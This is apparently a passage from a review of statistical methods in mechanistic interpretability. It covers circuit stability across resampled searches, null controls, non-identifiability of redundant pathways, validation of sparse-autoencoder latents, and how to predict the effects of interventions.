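A single average overlap doesn't show which parts of a circuit are stable. To find out, the researcher can repeat the whole search on, say, 100 resampled datasets and report the share of the resulting circuits that contain each edge. If her prompts come from templates, she should resample whole templates, as she would for the standard error of a single effect.

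Suppose ten edges appear in every circuit and another 20 each appear in half of them, independently. The circuits then have 20 edges on average, and two of them typically share 15 out of 25 distinct edges. Their overlap is about 0.6, even though half of an average circuit never changes. Counting how often each edge appears would identify the stable edges, which can't be done from the average overlap alone.

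Méloux and colleagues published how often each edge appeared across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, found by varying the data and several settings at once. Of the 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 231 in at least 10% of them and 94 in at least 30%. The published ranking shows four edges above 80%, although the accompanying text gives seven. The most frequent edge, in 91.5% of circuits, runs from the MLP block in layer 10 (counting from zero) to the output. Readers can be more confident in that edge than in the many found in only a few circuits, though an edge could also appear often because the method always overrates it.

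An edge that the search rarely selects may still be useful. If either of two edges can do a job and the search keeps one at random, each will appear in about half the circuits, even though every circuit needs one of them. Keeping only edges that appear every time can therefore remove essential parts. In the 1.4B Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions retained 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In all the models above 70M, edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Whatever rule the researcher uses, she should test the combined circuit on prompts not used in the search.

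Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of 18 edges would have to share 16 to reach it. They stress that the figure is tentative, and their results show that it shouldn't be the only test, since the only circuit that passed in their bootstrap experiment had a single edge. A network with interchangeable edges could also fail even if every search found a circuit that worked.

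The overlap expected by chance puts the figure in context. If two circuits have a and b edges in a network of N, random selection would give them about ab/N edges in common, so the expected overlap is roughly

(ab/N) / (a + b − ab/N)

The overlap expected by chance is about 0.0003 for two 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, so sharing even one edge is unusual. For the smallest Pythia model it is 0.18, because each circuit contains nearly a third of the network. Purely random edges are an easy baseline to beat, so the researcher should also report the overlap with circuits that the same search finds for an unrelated task.

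Before seeing the results, the researcher should also list the settings she considers reasonable, then report the circuit from each combination. For example, three scoring methods, two ways of combining scores, two kinds of replacement activation and two cut-offs make 24 combinations. For each, she can report the circuit's size, its overlap with the other circuits, its error on new prompts and the error of an empty circuit. She should group settings by the effect they measure, since circuits for different effects need not agree. If she drops circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour, she should decide in advance what counts as failure and say how many she dropped. Choosing the most stable combination afterwards would be another search over the results.

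With 100 resamples each, 24 combinations require 2,400 searches. This may be practical with attribution patching, but not with slower methods. The 75 ACDC circuits in Pythia took about 447 GPU-hours, or about six each, so a researcher using ACDC might be limited to a few combinations with about five datasets each. Five is the minimum that Makou and colleagues recommend for models with a billion or more parameters. Five searches can show that an edge is unstable, but an edge that appears in all five could still have a true selection frequency as low as 55%, because an edge with that frequency would appear in all five about 5% of the time.

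## What passing a statistical test leaves unproved

A researcher's account of how a network works can still be wrong even if the circuit it describes outperforms random circuits and any found in untrained networks, remains significant after correction for the size of the search, and has a faithfulness estimate with a narrow uncertainty interval. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail.

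| Failure | Example | What nulls, corrections and intervals can do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A head with no effect passes by chance in a search of 144 | Corrections limit false positives, and intervals show the remaining uncertainty |
| Poor fit | Even the best small circuit often disagrees with the network | An interval for the error on new prompts reveals the problem but can't remove it |
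| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits match the network equally well | Nothing, because both circuits pass |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read sentiment from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the network computes sentiment | A well-chosen null often exposes the mismatch |

The untrained BERT results showed two of these failures. The uncorrected correlations were estimation error, and the probe's success measured something other than what was claimed.

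A circuit may match the full network poorly because the search missed a better circuit or because no small circuit can reproduce the network's behavior. Some of the Llama circuits for subject–verb agreement gave a different answer from the full network on about three quarters of prompts. Testing more prompts would measure that error more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

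A null can reveal that a score doesn't support a claim only if it lacks the claimed property and keeps whatever else could produce the score. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example where the usual comparison with random neurons was not enough to show that selected neurons carry a model's knowledge of capital cities. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions.

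Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the model needs for all of them. Random neurons were a suitable null for testing whether these neurons matter, but not for testing whether they hold facts about particular countries.

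### Two pathways that each suffice

No choice of null solves non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues ask a researcher to specify the questions an explanation must answer about the network, the explanations she will consider, and how she will measure error. Her task is identifiable if exactly one of those explanations has the lowest average error. Otherwise, she could collect unlimited data of the same kind and still not know which explanation to choose.

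In their example, the input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals the input. There are four possible circuits. Each has the components outside it ablated to zero, so later changes to those components don't affect its output.

| | Errors on ordinary inputs | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
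|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | – | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | None | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | None | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | None | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | Wrong whenever X = 1 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the circuits make no errors. If the researcher tests the A-only circuit on a million inputs and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.000003. She would get the same figure for the B-only circuit. Correcting for the four circuits she tried makes no difference, because neither result is due to chance.

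Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one that contains both A and B, but still leaves the other two tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between those two circuits.

Changing one component at a time does show which circuit matches the full network. When the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the B-only circuit still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way. Only the circuit with both components matches the network every time. In a real network, the researcher could set A to 1 by patching in its activation from an input where X is 1.

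She has to compare each circuit's predictions with the results, though, and not just rank components by how much ablating them hurts performance. Ablating A alone changes nothing, because B still supplies the answer, and ablating B alone changes nothing either, so a ranking would suggest that neither matters.

If at least one candidate answers every question exactly, adding new kinds of intervention can shorten the list of perfect explanations but never lengthen it, so the researcher can't make her explanation unique by testing fewer kinds. In this example, the interventions that would separate the circuits were obvious. In a large network, a redundant pathway may take over only in some contexts, and Méloux and colleagues describe finding suitable interventions as an open problem. Until someone finds such interventions, they recommend reporting every explanation that fits, which here means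 reporting that either pathway suffices.

### Rival explanations in language models

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations. The explanations may describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, as the A-only and B-only circuits do.

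Some evidence suggests that large models have redundant pathways. In work cited by Makou and colleagues, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering had several pathways that supplied the answer at once, each drawing on a different part of the text. But two circuits with different edges are not always redundant pathways. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured what its alternative circuits did and found they were not functionally interchangeable.

 

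Yavuz looked for alternatives among individual neurons, using two-step questions. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for instance, a model has to get from the tower to France and from France to Paris. Yavuz patched 12 selected neurons with their activations from the simpler question about the country. In three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as France, on 28 of 32 questions, while patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

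Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer on 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. A paper could have presented either subset as the neurons responsible for the answer.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models contain separate pathways, because the neurons' effects roughly added up, so any subset with a large enough total would change the answer. Alternatives were also more common when the model was less confident to begin with (13 of 15 questions, against 4 of 13 when it was more confident), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Reporting each neuron's own effect would be less ambiguous than reporting only whether the answer changed.

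### A null test that rejected every null

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines what a test establishes about the candidates it accepts. In one experiment, nulls exposed a flaw in the test. The researchers fitted maps from the activations of one Pythia model to those of another. They accepted a map if it predicted the second model's activations well or if the two sets of activations scored above 0.5 on CKA, a common measure of similarity. This test accepted 12 of 20 nulls. Rotating a map at random ruined its predictions but didn't change the CKA score, because CKA compares the two sets of activations without using the map.

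The experiment on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had the opposite outcome. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labelled each latent with the next token (a word or word fragment) that was most over-represented where the latent was active. A latent passed if that token was more than four times as common there as in the text overall.

The study tried four nulls for each SAE: a random direction, a latent's direction with its values scrambled, a latent's direction with noise added, and a latent that was almost never active. The test rejected all 16, but the study acknowledges that these nulls were easy to reject. None had an enrichment score above 1.2, not even the noisy copies of latents that had originally scored between 137 and 187.

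The researchers then took the 150 most enriched latents from each SAE and ablated them on new text. A latent passed this second test if ablating it harmed predictions of its labelled token significantly more than predictions of other tokens. Of the 405 latents they could compare with matched controls, 183 (45%) passed. Only 0.5% of the controls, which were latents with similar activity but different labels, passed. The 95% interval for the difference is 29 to 58 percentage points.

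Enrichment is informative, since the enriched latents passed about 90 times as often as the controls. But more than half of the enriched latents did not show the specific effect their labels suggest.

The share also depends on which latents it includes. For 191 of the original 600, the labelled token was too rare in the new text to test. Counting those as failures would lower the share to 0.31, but that seems too harsh, because 118 of them had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article.

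### How the power of the ablation test affects the result

A latent can fail the ablation test because it has no specific effect or because the test misses the effect. If π is the share of latents with a real effect, then

share that pass = π × power + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

With a false-positive rate of 0.005, an observed share of 0.45 could mean several things:

| Power of the ablation test | Implied share of latents with a real effect |
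|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 75% |
| 0.45 | 100% |

To estimate the test's power, the researchers used the gradient of the labelled token's score to find directions that should affect that token, then ablated them. The test detected 90% of these directions in Pythia-160M. In the same model, 40% of the enriched latents passed the test, which would imply that about 44% have a specific effect.

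That estimate is probably too low. The gradient directions should have unusually strong effects on the labelled token, so the test may have less power for ordinary latents. The check failed in Pythia-410M. At one layer, ablating the gradient direction harmed the labelled token less than other tokens 93% of the time, so the test's power there is unknown.

The choice of intervention matters too. When the researchers activated latents where those latents were normally inactive, 65% helped the model predict the labelled token, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The researchers ran no matched controls for activation, so the results don't show how many unrelated latents would also have passed.

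*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows how the two interventions can disagree completely. Bal trained SAEs on a small artificial network with known features and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction closely matched it, ignoring the sign. The matching latent was never active when the feature was present for 2 of 22 recovered features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a poor one.

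Some of these cases arose because the network had stored two features in exactly opposite directions. A latent for one feature then matches the other exactly, except for the sign, but is never active for it. Ablating the latent has no effect on the other feature, but pushing the activations along the latent's direction changes that feature strongly. Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 small, which recovered only seven concepts, one of which had an inactive match.

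### From association to intervention

Researchers often select latents because their activations vary with a behaviour across prompts, then ablate or amplify them to change that behaviour. Guo and colleagues proved that this covariation doesn't in general determine what the intervention will do.

Suppose a network's output depends on two activations, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ equals 3 on every prompt the researcher has. Two formulas fit her data equally well:

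output = h₁

output = h₁ + 5 × (h₂ − 3)

The two formulas agree on every prompt, so any correlation, p-value or probe calculated from those prompts is the same under both. But raising h₂ by 1 does nothing under the first formula and adds 5 to the output under the second. If the 5 were −5, the output would fall instead. Her data therefore can't determine the size or direction of the effect, and more prompts will help only if h₂ varies among them.

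The proof applies this idea to any direction in which the observed activations never differ, so it also covers activations that always move together. If h₁ and h₂ are equal on every prompt and the output depends only on h₂, a probe on h₁ will predict the output perfectly, even though changing h₁ alone has no effect.

Guo and colleagues measured how far real interventions move activations outside the observed range. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 prompts per group in the evaluation data. The median steering edit had more than 99.9% of its length outside the directions in which a group's activations differed. The small groups largely explain this figure, because 11 prompts can differ along at most ten directions, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A large, varied collection of text would cover many more directions.

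A researcher with access to the network's weights can get the missing information from gradients. The approximate effect of an intervention is

effect ≈ average over prompts of (change in activations · gradient)

This is the calculation behind attribution patching. Guo and colleagues tested it in four language models by separately ablating latents that had passed a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for association with a task. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted the effect's sign correctly in 91–97% of cases across the models, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe.

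The probe got fewer signs right than random guessing, which would get about half, because it used only the last position in the prompt. Many latents were active only at earlier positions, and for those the probe predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Probes that averaged over all positions largely avoided this problem, but their predictions still differed in sign from the gradient's for 16–54% of latents.

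The effects also differed in size. For small changes along the selected latents' directions, the median effect according to the gradient was only 3–5% of what the probe implied. In the larger Gemma model, almost a third of the 457 latent–task pairs had a negligible average ablation effect by the gradient calculation, even though every pair had passed the correction. The correction had limited false claims of association, as intended.

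Gradient predictions are less reliable for large interventions. When Guo and colleagues pushed activations by five times a latent's largest observed value, the measured response differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half the predicted value for 65–74% of the selected pairs. Researchers have to run interventions that large to measure their effects.

### The dispute over standards

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to state what they are explaining, test the explanation against explicit nulls, report the uncertainty and say which alternatives remain. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes a similar rule for causal claims. Researchers would say in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, one assumption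 is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five of the ten treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about the papers' main text. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and don't present the counts as estimates for the whole field.

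Méloux and colleagues respond to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a general statistical framework. They reply that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting a probe's flexibility or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This description is fair, but the objection is partly right about non-identifiability. Finding the answer in the two-pathway network took a different experiment, and no statistical analysis of the old one would have found it.

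Méloux and colleagues accept the exemption for exploratory research, so it is less contentious, but it is hard to decide when exploration ends. Someone who ranks latents by correlation to decide which ones to ablate is relying on a claim about interventions, and Guo and colleagues' results show how unreliable it can be to infer the effects of interventions from correlations.

Others would judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task. Méloux and colleagues largely agree but point out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null or measure of uncertainty. If amplifying a latent makes a model refuse 5% more harmful requests, the researcher still needs to know what a random direction of the same strength would do. Usefulness can also depend on finding every pathway, since an engineer who removed only A would fail to disable the two-pathway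 network.

Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, and they may see causal abstraction as the way to find out which. Méloux and colleagues don't reject this view, but they reply that realists need evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability matters to realists most of all. Interchange interventions distinguish the circuits in the two-pathway example, but in larger networks a high score for one algorithm doesn't rule out an equally high score for another. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect scores even in random networks when they allowed flexible alignment maps.

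Even researchers who favour these checks may not want reviewers to use them as a pass mark. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) argues that checks such as reproducibility and preregistration can help reviewers, but that treating them as necessary and sufficient signs of good research holds science back. Her argument concerns automated peer review in science generally, but a fixed rule would have similar problems in interpretability. The claim that Qwen's 12 neurons store facts about capitals would have passed a rule requiring a comparison with random neurons. Requiring 100 random networks would take little compute for a linear probe but would rule out many studies of sparse autoencoders.
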